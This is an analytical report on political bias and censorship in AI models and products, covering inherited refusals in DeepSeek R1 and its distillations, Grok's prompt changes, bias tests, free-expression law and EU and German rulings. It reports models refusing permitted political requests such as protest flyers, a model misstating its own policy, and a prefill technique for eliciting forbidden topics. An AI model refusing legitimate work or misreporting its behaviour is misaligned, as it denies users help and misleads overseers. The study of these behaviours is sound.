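Other biases transferred less consistently. The lowest correlation for any model was 0.98 for age, 0.69 for religion and 0.42 for nationality. The researchers tried several prompts designed to reduce bias, but none worked consistently across models and tasks. That matches the experiments in which telling agents to ignore an item's source had almost no effect.

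The findings on stereotypes about nurses and carpenters come from old models and may not hold for political opinions in newer ones. *Do language models favor their home countries?* (2025) measured how much four leading models favoured particular world leaders and how this affected their acceptance of misinformation. The effect on misinformation was uneven, and the favouritism did not simply follow nationality, since DeepSeek's model favoured China but also rated some Western leaders highly. The Japanese election study is closer to real use. Three of the models it tested in March 2026 recommended the Communist Party about as often with web search as without it, so retrieved pages evidently don't always replace a leaning from training.

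These experiments all compare a model with itself under different conditions. A more direct test of the Board's claim would be to ask the same political questions of a current model and a dozen commercial products built on it.

### Censorship that passes from model to model

The best evidence of political restrictions passing from one model to another concerns DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025 whose weights anyone can download. Chinese companies' own chatbots add filters outside the model, and these don't apply when a foreign company runs the weights on its own computers. But *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* cites research in which R1's censorship persisted across languages and also appeared in models distilled from it, so filters can't be the whole cause.

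Distillation means training one model on another's answers. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from R1 to train six smaller models, four based on Alibaba's Qwen and two on Meta's Llama. *R1dacted* (2025) tested all six on the 10,030 prompts it had used to study R1's censorship. In one example, a distilled model refused to say how questions about Tiananmen Square affected "virtual citizen credits".

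The Llama versions show that a model can lose its original behaviour. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) searched for subjects that models refuse to discuss. They wrote the start of the model's answer, such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes", and let the model continue. They then had the model write six requests about each topic it listed, and counted the topic as forbidden if the model failed to handle at least half of them. They used each forbidden topic to start another round.

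Meta's Llama 3.3 70B did not refuse any of the topic groups sensitive to China's Communist Party, but the version that DeepSeek distilled from R1 refused them, including Taiwan, human rights and the pandemic. A company could therefore build on a model with an American name and still get Chinese restrictions. This case fits well with Steed and colleagues' emphasis on the data used for further training.

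### Removing the censorship from R1

eWeek reports that Perplexity's team wrote that it had to reduce R1's bias and censorship before it could use the model in its search products. The problem affects more than political questions. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* gives the example of an investor asking what a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would do to the share price of the chip company Nvidia. Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics, used a classifier to find users' prompts about them, and trained R1 further to answer such prompts.

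Perplexity released the result as R1 1776 in February 2025. In its description of the model, *R1 1776*, the company reports that it used over 1,000 examples in several languages to check that the model was fully "uncensored". It also reports that the model's mathematics and reasoning were as good as before.

Independent tests found that some censorship remained in R1 1776. A developer known as xlr8harder gave several models 50 requests critical of the Chinese government. R1 1776 refused many of them in Chinese, according to Business Ghana's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an American model, also complied less often in Chinese than in English. The developer suspects this is because so much Chinese training text is censored. However, Claude had translated the requests, and the developer could not check the translations.

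Rager and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 refused none of the politically sensitive topics they tested at full precision, but refused ten groups of them once compressed. Many companies compress models to save memory, for instance by storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the compressed version stopped reasoning at once and replied that it could not answer.

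An engineer at Perplexity confirmed that customers of its service for developers got the compressed model, although the company had evaluated the uncompressed one. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. The problem may have arisen because further training changes most weights only slightly, and rounding can undo slight changes.

Compression does not always bring censorship back. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes projects that removed most of R1's political refusals by editing or compressing the weights most associated with them. It concludes that the censorship can be removed, though not easily. Companies that remove an inherited restriction still have to test the exact version their customers will use, in every language those customers speak. Perplexity's page for the full-size R1 1776 lists 12 compressed versions, each of which would need its own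 test.

### Do American products pass on Chinese censorship?

Perplexity retrained R1 to remove its censorship. Other American companies adapt Chinese models for customer service or programming, and may not have checked them for censorship. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two congressional committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that a company that adopts a model also takes on the priorities and assumptions of the people who trained it.

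Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The food delivery company DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its coding tool Cursor, on a model from China's Moonshot AI. This became public only after an outside developer recognised the Moonshot model, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

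The committees have good reason to call the underlying models censored. Pan and Xu found in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that Chinese models refuse political questions substantially more often than other models. When the investigation began in April, the House Homeland Security Committee cited federal tests in which leading Chinese models repeated the Communist Party's narratives far more often than comparable American ones. In October, CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reported on new research that found censorship and China-friendly narratives in Qwen itself.

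The evidence shows that popular American products contain censored models and that censorship could reach their users, but not that it has. For example, it doesn't show whether Airbnb's guests receive censored answers. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) describes an investigation into where the models came from, how developers trained them and how companies acquire them. The committees reviewed the companies' internal evaluation records, but none of their five main findings is that an American product gave its users a censored answer.

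For many of these products, the risk is probably small. A model that summarises complaints about broken heating will rarely encounter subjects like Tiananmen Square. But someone planning a trip to Taipei or Hong Kong might ask Airbnb's assistant about politics or protests, and the company's customisation may not have changed how the model answers. A slanted answer would be harder to notice than a refusal. According to Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026), researchers got Qwen3 to describe guidelines for giving positive answers about China's international reputation. Models are unreliable at explaining their own behaviour, so this only suggests what to test for.

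Mentioning a political subject can also affect a model's work on tasks that aren't political. Bot Mutiny reports that the committees cite research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure computer code when the prompt mentioned a politically sensitive topic. A programmer building a website for a Tibetan charity could therefore get less secure code without asking a political question. This research tested models too, so it shows another way a bias could reach users but doesn't show that Cursor has passed it on.

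Anyone with an Airbnb account could ask the company's assistant a few dozen questions about Taiwan and compare its answers with Qwen's. If the assistant declined every question unrelated to bookings, Airbnb's restrictions would prevent the comparison from revealing the model's.

### Biases that the product's maker adds

Product makers can also add political bias that the foundation model doesn't have. The clearest examples come from xAI, which develops Grok's model and runs the chatbot.

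In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore all sources that mentioned Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee who had come from OpenAI had made the change without asking, and that the company had reversed it. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. The company said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt, and promised to start publishing Grok's system prompts.

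In its published prompts in July, xAI told Grok to treat media viewpoints as biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. Within days, Grok was praising Hitler on X. xAI apologized and blamed an update that had been active for 16 hours and was independent of the underlying language model.

That explanation is plausible, since Grok's behaviour changed much faster than anyone could have retrained the model. But a prompt can only bring out what a model is able to write, so training also played some part. It is harder to know whether the February and May changes really lacked approval, because only xAI could investigate. Either way, a sentence or two in the prompt changed the sources or opinions that every user of the chatbot received. A company that built its own product on Grok's model might not have had the same problem, because it would have written its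 own system prompt.

In December 2023, Google announced that it would limit the election questions its AI products answered, "out of an abundance of caution". It began applying the limits in 2024, when the United States, India and many other countries held elections. Its chatbot, Gemini, suggested using Google Search instead. In March 2025, the news site *TechCrunch* found that Gemini still declined many political questions after rival chatbots had become more willing to answer them.

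The study of the 2026 Senate races found that Google's models can handle such questions, so the earlier restriction was mostly a decision about the product. It stopped Gemini from giving voters correct answers as well as wrong ones. Because Google had announced the restriction, people could at least criticise it and look elsewhere, whereas Grok's users had no reason to suspect that its prompt excluded certain sources.

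### The companies' own tests of political bias

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in late 2025. OpenAI asked its models about 500 questions on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. It reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors, and that strongly worded liberal questions pulled the answers furthest from neutrality. In a sample of real ChatGPT conversations, it found signs of political bias in fewer than 0.01% of answers. Most people ask ChatGPT about things like recipes, homework and code, so this figure would be tiny even if many of its political answers were biased.

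Anthropic tested six models with 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one for an essay in favour of a Democratic policy and another for an essay in favour of the Republican alternative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether each model's two answers showed equal effort. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded its own answers, but its score was the fourth highest, and Anthropic published the method so that others could repeat the test.

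These scores cover only the kind of bias the companies tested for. In Anthropic's test, neither Claude model refused more than about 5% of requests, but both refused many of the Oversight Board's requests to criticise particular governments and leaders. A model can treat Democrats and Republicans alike and still be much more willing to criticise the King of England than the King of Thailand.

The scores also may not carry over to other companies' products. A company that builds on Claude can change the system prompt, add web search or restrict the sources, and each of these changes could bias answers that were balanced before.

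### When the product's maker chooses the sources

A product maker that can't retrain a model can still choose which sources it uses. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026), a University of Iceland study, tested that choice in a public information service about the European Union before Iceland's referendum of August 2026 on reopening membership talks. Google's Gemini models answered 287 questions twice, once using about 670 articles that experts had written for the service and once using an open web search. Five social science students with a background in European affairs then reviewed most of the answers.

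Reviewers objected to at least one source in 35% of the web answers, usually because they considered it untrustworthy. The figure was 6% for answers from the curated articles, but the comparison is unfair because reviewers could object to those articles only for being out of date. Most objections also came from a single reviewer, without a second opinion.

Using curated articles gave better control over sources, but the model answered the question in only 48.5% of reviews, compared with 91.5% for web search. The articles dated from 2011 to 2013, and when they did not cover a question, the response usually stated this. Among answers that addressed the question, reviewers considered 87% of the curated ones publishable with minor edits, compared with 72% of those from the web. A curated collection is therefore a good remedy for poor sources if somebody keeps it up to date. It also gives whoever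 chooses the articles a lot of power, which is a concern when the service receives government money during a referendum campaign.

A simpler remedy is to list trusted websites in the system prompt. When the researchers tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, the share of citations to those websites rose only from 12% to 21%.

An accidental result is more relevant to whether products inherit a model's bias. In its 287 web answers, the service never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source. In the experiment with the list of websites, the same model answered the same questions with nearly the same prompt, and cited RÚV 50 times with the list and 50 times without it. The Icelandic news outlets cited by the service had audiences to the right of the population, while the audiences of those cited in the experiment matched the population almost exactly. The only known differences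 were that the model had to fill in a structured list of citations in the experiment, and that the two ran a few days apart.

A political lean in a product's citations can therefore come from a technical detail nobody considered political. Einarsson and colleagues conclude that the choice of sources depends on the whole configuration, not just the model and its prompt. So an audit of one product is a poor guide to which sources another product with the same model will cite.

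### Can one model exclude the same people everywhere?

A bias does more harm if people cannot escape it by switching products. Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many organisations rely on the same system, or on systems with shared parts. The same people or publishers could then lose out everywhere.

Suppose five shopping agents each leave out 20% of 10,000 small shops. If their omissions are independent, the chance that all five leave out a given shop is 0.2 to the fifth power, or 0.032%, so only about three shops are missing from all five. If the agents all leave out the same shops, 2,000 are missing from all five. An auditor who tests the agents one at a time would not see the difference, because each leaves out 20% in both cases. The auditor can instead count the shops that every agent leaves out and divide by the number expected if the omissions were independent. If 160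 shops were missing from all five, the ratio would be about 50.

*Picking on the Same Person* used a ratio of this kind to test whether shared components produce shared failures. Systems that shared training data failed the same people more often than expected by chance. Results for systems that shared a foundation model were mixed, and depended heavily on how the researchers had adapted the model to each task. Those models were much older and smaller than today's, but the Icelandic results also suggest that adaptation matters a great deal.

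Current products also cite very different sources, even when they use models from the same family, as Google's AI Overviews and Gemini do. One product may therefore often cite a newspaper that another leaves out.

However, products can cite different sources and still leave out the same ones. In Yang's data, right-leaning news outlets received hardly any citations from OpenAI, Google or Perplexity, and none of Song and colleagues' agents favoured Expedia. A travel company or news outlet in this position gains little from competition between AI developers.

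These shared dislikes may come from similar training data, which is how Khan and colleagues explain shared preferences. If models from different companies all learned from the same pages, using several of them would help less than one might expect. Washington recommends avoiding monocultures in training data. Some shared dislikes may be justified, since shoppers benefit when every agent avoids a shop that sells fakes.

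When many products share a model, its developer can also improve thousands of them at once by correcting a bias. But companies that download the model's weights don't get the correction until they replace their copy. DoorDash estimated that replacing its copy of one Chinese model, which it had built into a larger system, could take up to six months.

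## Does leaving things out restrict free expression?

A private company is usually responsible for a bias, whether it comes from the model or the product. International human rights law is meant mainly to limit governments, so an omission can harm free expression without violating that law.

### What Article 19 protects

The main treaty on free expression is the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966). Its Article 19 gives everyone the right to hold opinions without interference, and allows no exceptions to that right. It also gives everyone freedom of expression, which covers readers as well as writers because it includes seeking, receiving and passing on all kinds of information and ideas, "regardless of frontiers".

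Freedom of expression has limits, unlike the right to hold opinions. A government may restrict it by law when the restriction is necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals. Under *General comment No. 34* (2011), the UN Human Rights Committee's official interpretation of the article, a restriction is necessary only if it is the least intrusive measure that works and the government shows a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat. A ban on a flyer that tells a crowd to burn down the town hall tonight could pass this test. A ban on insulting the king would probably fail, since the Committee considers heads of state legitimate targets of criticism and has expressed concern about lèse-majesté laws.

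The same conditions apply when a government restricts a search engine. The comment was written too early to mention chatbots, but it covers internet-based ways of spreading information in general, so the conditions should apply to AI search too.

The Covenant binds only the states that have joined it. If a ministry orders an AI company to leave opposition newspapers out of its answers, the state has to justify the order under Article 19, but a company that leaves them out on its own initiative hasn't violated the Covenant. The Committee adds that states must protect people from private acts that impair their freedom of expression, but only as far as the right can apply between private persons. It is therefore unclear whether a government has to do anything about a biased chatbot.

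### What the UN asks of companies

The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights partly fill this gap. Under the principles, companies should avoid harming human rights and address any harm they are involved in, wherever they operate and whatever local law requires. When local law conflicts with human rights, companies should look for ways to honour those rights as far as they can. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the principles unanimously in 2011, but they are not legally binding, as Privacy International's *United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* notes.

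The principles cover a company's "omissions" as well as its actions, meaning failures to act rather than information left out of an answer. A developer that never checks whether its model refuses to criticise some governments more often than others could therefore fall short of the principles, even if it did not intend the difference.

The principles also ask companies that build on someone else's model to try to prevent harm that is directly linked to their products through a business relationship, even if they did not contribute to it. How much they should do depends on their influence over the other company and on how severe the harm is. Airbnb can customise its copy of Qwen, so it can reasonably be expected to test the assistant for censorship. A garden centre that rents a model from OpenAI can be expected to do less, because it has little influence over how OpenAI trains the model and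 a biased choice of weedkiller is a minor harm.

### The user, the speaker and the public

An omission can affect the person who asks, the speaker who wants to be found, and the public, which needs a range of views. Their interests often differ. Suppose an AI answer about a council meeting cites the BBC instead of a local newspaper that reported the same facts. The user loses almost nothing, but the newspaper loses a possible reader. If this happens every time and the newspaper closes, the public loses the only reporter who attended the meetings.

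The user's interest is the easiest to connect to Article 19, because the article protects seeking and receiving information. A user who asks for a protest flyer is also a speaker, since the flyer is meant to express their own opinion.

Other speakers have a weaker claim, because the right to impart information doesn't include a right to an audience, and no website is entitled to be one of the three that ChatGPT cites. A speaker has more reason to complain if a model rejects an article because of who published it. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the same right-leaning article did much better under the name of a centrist or left-leaning outlet. A newspaper that blocks AI crawlers has chosen not to be found, so its absence restricts nobody's freedom to speak, although users may still not see its reporting.

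The public's interest also has some basis in the Covenant. The UN Human Rights Committee says that the public has a right to receive what the media produce, and that states should encourage independent and diverse media so that people can receive a wide range of information and ideas. This interest depends on what many answers contain together, so no single answer can satisfy or violate it.

### A protest in Brisbane

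The Oversight Board's idea of "censorship by proxy" concerns people who ask an AI model for help with speech that is legal where they live. Its example is a group in Brisbane, Australia, that wants to protest against events in China or Saudi Arabia. China may punish such a protest at home but has no authority over one in Brisbane. If a model refuses to write a flyer for the protest because it has absorbed China's restrictions, the protesters face a limit that Australian law does not impose.

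The Oversight Board contrasts this with how social media companies have handled restrictive laws. A platform that has to hide a post in Thailand can often leave it visible everywhere else. This still harms people in Thailand, but it keeps the law's effect within the country. But a refusal that a model learned in training can affect a user in Brisbane as much as one in Bangkok, as well as companies and international organisations that use the model in their work.

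The argument is convincing about the effect of the refusals, but "censorship" suggests that someone intended that effect. The Board found no evidence that any government had asked for the refusals. Refusing to make a flyer for a protest in Brisbane because of the danger to protesters in Saudi Arabia would be misplaced caution rather than obedience to the Saudi government. The protesters in Brisbane would have no flyer either way, so the cause matters mainly for deciding who should fix the problem and how.

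The Board wants companies to tell users when a law or a government's request has influenced a refusal, and to name the country. This has worked on social media, where, in 2024, Meta followed the Board's advice to tell people why it had removed their posts, including when a government had asked for the removal. Such notices suit restrictions that someone chose to impose. If a refusal comes from the training data, the company may not know which law, if any, is behind it, and the model's own explanation is unreliable. For those refusals, the Board's other proposal, that developers check for human rights problems throughout training and testing, is more useful.

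### Selection and the freedom to edit

When a model retrieves a page but doesn't cite it, the omission usually doesn't restrict free expression, because every answer has to select what to include. The user can also always ask for more.

Limited space doesn't justify selecting by the wrong criterion, such as choosing a product for the shop's name when a competitor's product meets more of the user's requirements. It also doesn't explain refusals. For example, a model that writes a flyer about Donald Trump but refuses to write one about Xi Jinping can't be doing so to save space, because the second flyer wouldn't need to be any longer.

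A company's owners and staff have freedom of expression too. A newspaper doesn't have to print every letter it receives, and a religious publisher could reasonably offer a chatbot that answers from its own tradition. Forcing every product to include every view would also restrict expression, and would give whoever enforced the rule a lot of power. This argument applies to choices a company makes openly, such as Google's announced limits on election questions.

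The objection is weaker when nobody chose what to leave out. The Icelandic information service, for example, apparently left out the national broadcaster because of a technical detail, not because an editor considered it unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4's refusals are also hard to defend as an editorial policy, because its stated policy of not targeting any political figure was false.

Companies may be making more choices than they admit. In the report by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, Greene and Shapiro argue that training data probably differ little between large commercial models, so differences in which opinions the models will generate arguments for must come largely from the companies' design decisions. The assumption about the data is unproven, but if it is right, the companies have a stronger claim to editorial freedom and can't also blame the results on training data from the internet.

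Another difference between a newspaper and a writing assistant is that readers take an editorial as the newspaper's own opinion, while a flyer the assistant writes for a protester expresses the protester's. A model that refuses to write the flyer is acting less like an editor than like a print shop that turns away customers with certain opinions. A print shop may have good reasons to refuse a job, but they seldom include protecting its own expression.

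### Can users go elsewhere?

Someone whose model refuses a request can switch to another. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash wrote every flyer that the Board requested, so a determined protester would have lost only a few minutes. This is a good reply to the charge of censorship when an ordinary chatbot refuses openly, unless the user has come to believe, from rules the model invented, that no chatbot would help.

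Users won't switch to another AI product over an omission they can't see, such as a newspaper they have never heard of. People also often use AI without choosing it, for example when an AI Overview appears above their search results or when their employer provides an assistant. Speakers who are left out can't solve the problem by switching. For example, a hotel site that most shopping agents avoid depends largely on customers finding it some other way.

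Users could discover some omissions by opening the links, but they rarely do. In 2025, the Pew Research Center reported on the browsing of 900 American adults. When a Google results page had an AI summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits and on a link inside the summary in only 1%. When there was no summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits.

The summaries may not have caused the difference between 8% and 15%. Google shows them more often for long queries and full questions, and people who ask a simple question may be less likely to click anyway. But the 1% figure doesn't depend on that comparison, and it shows that links are weak protection against a slanted summary, even if every link is correct.

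Fewer clicks also harm speakers. *AI, Antitrust, and the Marketplace of Ideas* (Stucke, 2026) describes a lawsuit against Google by Penske Media, the publisher of *Rolling Stone*. Penske blames AI Overviews for a loss of more than 33% of its traffic since 2024. Google replies that the summaries lead people to search more and give websites new opportunities to be discovered. The number of American searches did rise by 1.5% to 2% after Google introduced AI Overviews, which is some evidence for Google's first claim. But that increase is too small to make up for the lost visits if people click half as often.

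### Poor sources and refused drafts

Leaving out poor sources usually serves readers. A voter is better off if an AI answer omits a fake local newspaper that only promotes one candidate. The newspaper's owner is still free to publish, and AI products can serve the public's interest in a range of views without spreading deception.

This defence covers filters that judge every source by the same standard of accuracy, but not a model that uses political leaning or fame as a substitute for accuracy. The Committee's rules for governments generally allow restrictions on specific content but not blanket bans on whole websites. Companies aren't bound by these rules, but the reasoning is sound, because an unreliable website can still publish a true story that nobody else has.

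Filtering is also harder to justify when the user has already chosen the source. The browsers in Xia and colleagues' study consistently refused to summarise articles from Breitbart. Someone who asks for a summary already has the article open, so a refusal doesn't protect them from it. A summary that pointed out the article's errors would do more good.

Another objection, which is correct, is that refusing to draft a text stops nobody from speaking. The protester in Brisbane can still write the flyer by hand. This is the main reason why a refusal is much less serious than a fine or an arrest. Article 19 protects people's freedom to express themselves, but it doesn't entitle them to help with writing.

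However, a recent immigrant with limited English may depend on help that a professional campaigner hardly needs. The immigrant may also have the most to say about the government they left. If the model helps people criticise the American president but not the Saudi crown prince, Saudi exiles are at a disadvantage compared with American protesters, even though both remain free to speak.

The objection also applies only to refusals to write. If an answer leaves out a candidate, a newspaper or a cheaper product, the user misses that information, and being able to write for themselves doesn't make up for it. A slanted draft can have more influence than a refused one. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had people write about whether social media is good for society, some with an AI assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side. The assistant affected both what people wrote and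 the opinions they reported afterwards.

### How much do slanted answers change opinions?

The longest test of a slanted chatbot in everyday use found only a small effect. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own AI assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After the voters had used it normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly gave some of them a version that argued against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It did this for eight weeks, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other voters kept the normal assistant, and at the end some of this group had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their mind.

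In a separate test during the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. It presented social media positively to some participants and gave others both advantages and disadvantages. The table shows the average effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's opinions vary.

| What the chatbot did | Change in opinion |
|---|---|
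| Argued covertly about basic income for eight weeks | 0.034 |
| Gave a positive instead of a balanced view of social media | 0.168 |
| Argued openly about basic income in one conversation | 0.36 |

Eight weeks of covert argument raised support for the chatbot's side by about one percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. The true effect of the covert argument on that measure could be zero.

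The covert version had few opportunities to influence its users' opinions. After five weeks, only a third of users in that group had had a conversation in which basic income came up. The researchers then added suggested topics and an economic news story to everyone's version, but 40% of the covert group still never encountered the subject. If the chatbot had no effect on that 40%, its average effect on the rest was 0.034/0.6, or about 0.06 standard deviations. That is still small, even though the researchers had picked basic income because they expected opinions about it to be easy to change.

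This is good evidence against the idea that a company could quietly change its users' political views by slipping political arguments into unrelated conversations. It is weaker evidence about omissions. A chatbot can bring up basic income only when the conversation provides an opening, but an omission happens when the user has already asked about the subject, for example by asking which Senate candidate to support.

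The social media test is closer to a test of omission, because the main difference between the two versions was whether the user heard about the disadvantages. Its effect was about five times as large as that of the covert arguments, and an effect of 0.101 standard deviations remained three weeks later. Participants were paid to discuss the subject, so the effect may be smaller when people ask out of curiosity and stop after one answer. The test also measured only opinions about social media, not politics.

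Leaving information out can do harm even if it doesn't change anyone's opinion. Article 19 protects the right to receive information, whether or not it persuades anyone. A voter who would have supported the same candidate anyway still loses something if an AI answer leaves out a serious scandal. But when opinions barely change, warnings that AI companies control what people think are exaggerated.

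### A few companies and one search index

The case for treating omissions by private companies as a public problem is much stronger if a few companies control what everyone can find. The UN Human Rights Committee asks states to prevent private media groups from becoming so dominant that they harm the diversity of sources and views. The Committee was referring to the mass media, but the concern applies equally to companies that select from what the media publish.

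Stucke argues that the search index matters more than the number of chatbots. A model needs a search engine to answer questions about recent events, and Google handles about 90% of searches outside China. Google uses these searches to learn which pages people find helpful, and Microsoft would need 17.5 years to collect the data that Google collects in 13 months. Rival AI companies therefore have to rely on Google, if it lets them, or accept worse results. OpenAI once asked Google for access to its search results, and Google declined.

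Stucke adds that Google typically gives a model only the first ten results. A view that Google ranks below tenth place would then be missing from every AI product that uses Google's index, including its competitors' products, and users would not find it by switching between these products.

In October 2025, the month after the activist Charlie Kirk was killed, he asked three models to check a blog post that mentioned the killing. ChatGPT and Claude both treated the mention as an error, and only Gemini had information about it. This supports his point less than he suggests, because it shows that models need to search but not that they need Google. Claude, at least, seems to have answered from its training without searching, and almost any search engine would have returned the news.

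The judge in the American government's search monopoly case against Google was more optimistic about competition. He found that AI companies were better placed, financially and technologically, to compete with Google than any traditional search company had been in decades, except perhaps Microsoft. OpenAI had also begun building its own search index. The audits described earlier give this view some support, since different models mostly cited different sources. Even Google's AI Overviews often cited websites from far down its ordinary results, so a page that ranks low for the user's original question can still be cited.

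Stucke's argument is still plausible for recent news and unusual questions, where a small index may contain nothing useful. Products that cite different sources can also present similar views. For example, right-leaning outlets made up a low share of the citations in several companies' products.

More companies would not necessarily mean better information either, as Stucke himself points out. Companies funded by advertising compete for attention, and people pay attention to hostile content. In one experiment he describes, a browser extension hid toxic posts from some users of Facebook, X and YouTube. Those users spent about 9% less time on Facebook and more on other sites such as Reddit. A platform that hides toxic posts can therefore lose users to one that doesn't. AI products funded by advertising could face the same pressure to hold people's attention, for example by telling them what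 they already believe.

In *Google's 'New Era for AI Search' May Threaten Democracy* (2026), Silva warns that AI search may leave people with too little shared information, which is almost the opposite of the concern about a single gatekeeper. Google's AI Mode, which has over a billion monthly users, can draw on a person's emails, photos and calendar to personalise its answers. Two people who ask the same question may then get different answers from different sources, and neither can check what the other saw. Silva argues that people need some common information to disagree productively. Ordinary search provided some, because most people got broadly similar results.

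Both problems could occur at once if a company left the same outlets out of everyone's answers and arranged the rest differently for each person. The harm would be hard to detect because no user could tell whether an outlet was missing only from their own answers or from everyone's. Auditors could detect it by comparing answers across many real accounts, but only if users or the company gave them access.

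A government that wants to protect the range of views can open markets or require companies to disclose what they leave out, without choosing any opinions itself. If it told AI companies which views to include, it would be restricting expression too, and would have to meet Article 19's conditions.

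## What do laws and governments require?

Few laws directly address what an AI answer leaves out. The European Union requires the largest search engines to look for risks to free expression and media pluralism, and German courts have held Google responsible for false statements in its AI answers. American law gives companies wide freedom to choose what they show, while Chinese law bans some content.

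### The EU's rules for very large search engines

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess every year whether their design or algorithms endanger free expression, media pluralism, elections or public debate. They must act on the risks they find, pay for an independent audit and publish a report. The European Commission can fine those that don't comply up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. Google Search and Bing have had these duties since 2023, and the Commission questioned both about their AI features in March 2024.

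The European Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026. It considers ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it responds to prompts partly by searching the web (*Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI had reported about 159 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function, according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). The additional duties that come with designation apply from January 2027, so OpenAI has not yet had to publish a risk assessment.

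It is unclear how far the duties extend to answers that ChatGPT writes without searching. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. If the Commission disagreed, the rules might cover an answer about a politician when the model searched for news but not when it relied on its training. A refusal to write a protest flyer would be one of the hardest cases to bring under the rules, because writing a flyer needs no search.

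The DSA also doesn't specify how many sources an answer should cite, or how often a local newspaper should appear. OpenAI has to decide what counts as a risk to media pluralism, and the Commission can then challenge its decision. This leaves companies room to overlook problems, but it also means no official has to write a list of acceptable newspapers.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act applies to foundation models whether or not a product uses them for search. Developers must publish a summary of their training data, have a policy for respecting copyright, and tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

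Developers of the most powerful models must also assess "systemic" risks. Under the voluntary code of practice that helps them comply, they should always examine the risks of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They should also consider threats to fundamental rights, but no specific rule prohibits a model from criticising one government more readily than another.

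The training summary could help explain some omissions. In its template, the Commission asks most developers to list the largest tenth of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content. For the Japanese election study, such a list might show that the Communist Party's newspaper was a large source and that the national newspapers were absent. It would not show how much the model learned from each site, or which sites a search product later retrieved.

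The Act offers little help to someone harmed by a particular answer. When two publishers sued Google in Munich, the court found that the Act would only have let them complain to an authority, so it decided the case under German law.

### Google's own words

In January 2026, people who searched for a German publisher's online shop together with the word *Betrugsmasche* (scam) got an AI Overview that began with "Yes". It described subscription traps and unexpected invoices for services such as business listings, based on phone calls that never took place, and advised readers how to respond. Google's autocomplete had suggested adding the word "scam" to the shop's name. The AI had confused the publisher with unrelated companies, and the first source it listed was a law firm's article that didn't mention the publisher.

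On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich barred Google from repeating most of these claims about the publisher and a related company (LG München I, 2026, case 26 O 869/26). Any breach could cost Google up to €250,000.

*A German Ruling on AI Overviews* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that German law distinguishes between direct and indirect liability. A conventional search engine is only indirectly liable for the pages it lists, so it usually has to act only after someone reports an obvious violation. The Munich court held Google directly liable because the AI Overview was Google's own statement. The AI had used its own words and structure and made claims that none of the linked pages contained. Google had chosen to offer the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms.

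Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court compared the overview to a newspaper headline, which can make a publisher liable even if the article corrects it. It added that an overview would be much less useful if people had to check every link. The court also rejected the comparison with ordinary search, because people need search to find anything on the internet but can manage without AI Overviews.

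The judges were also concerned that victims would otherwise have nobody to sue. The websites the overview drew on had never made the false claims, and under the rules for ordinary search, Google would only have had to correct obvious errors.

Google said it would appeal and described the case as one of "specific and narrow errors", according to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*. Another court, the regional court in Aachen, has already adopted the reasoning. On 24 September 2026, it issued an order against Google over its AI Mode, which had attributed another professor's criminal conviction to a doctor. Pfitzer (2026) reports in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* that Google had refused to act on the doctor's complaint, and that the court remarked that Google could have discovered the error by putting his objections to its own AI.

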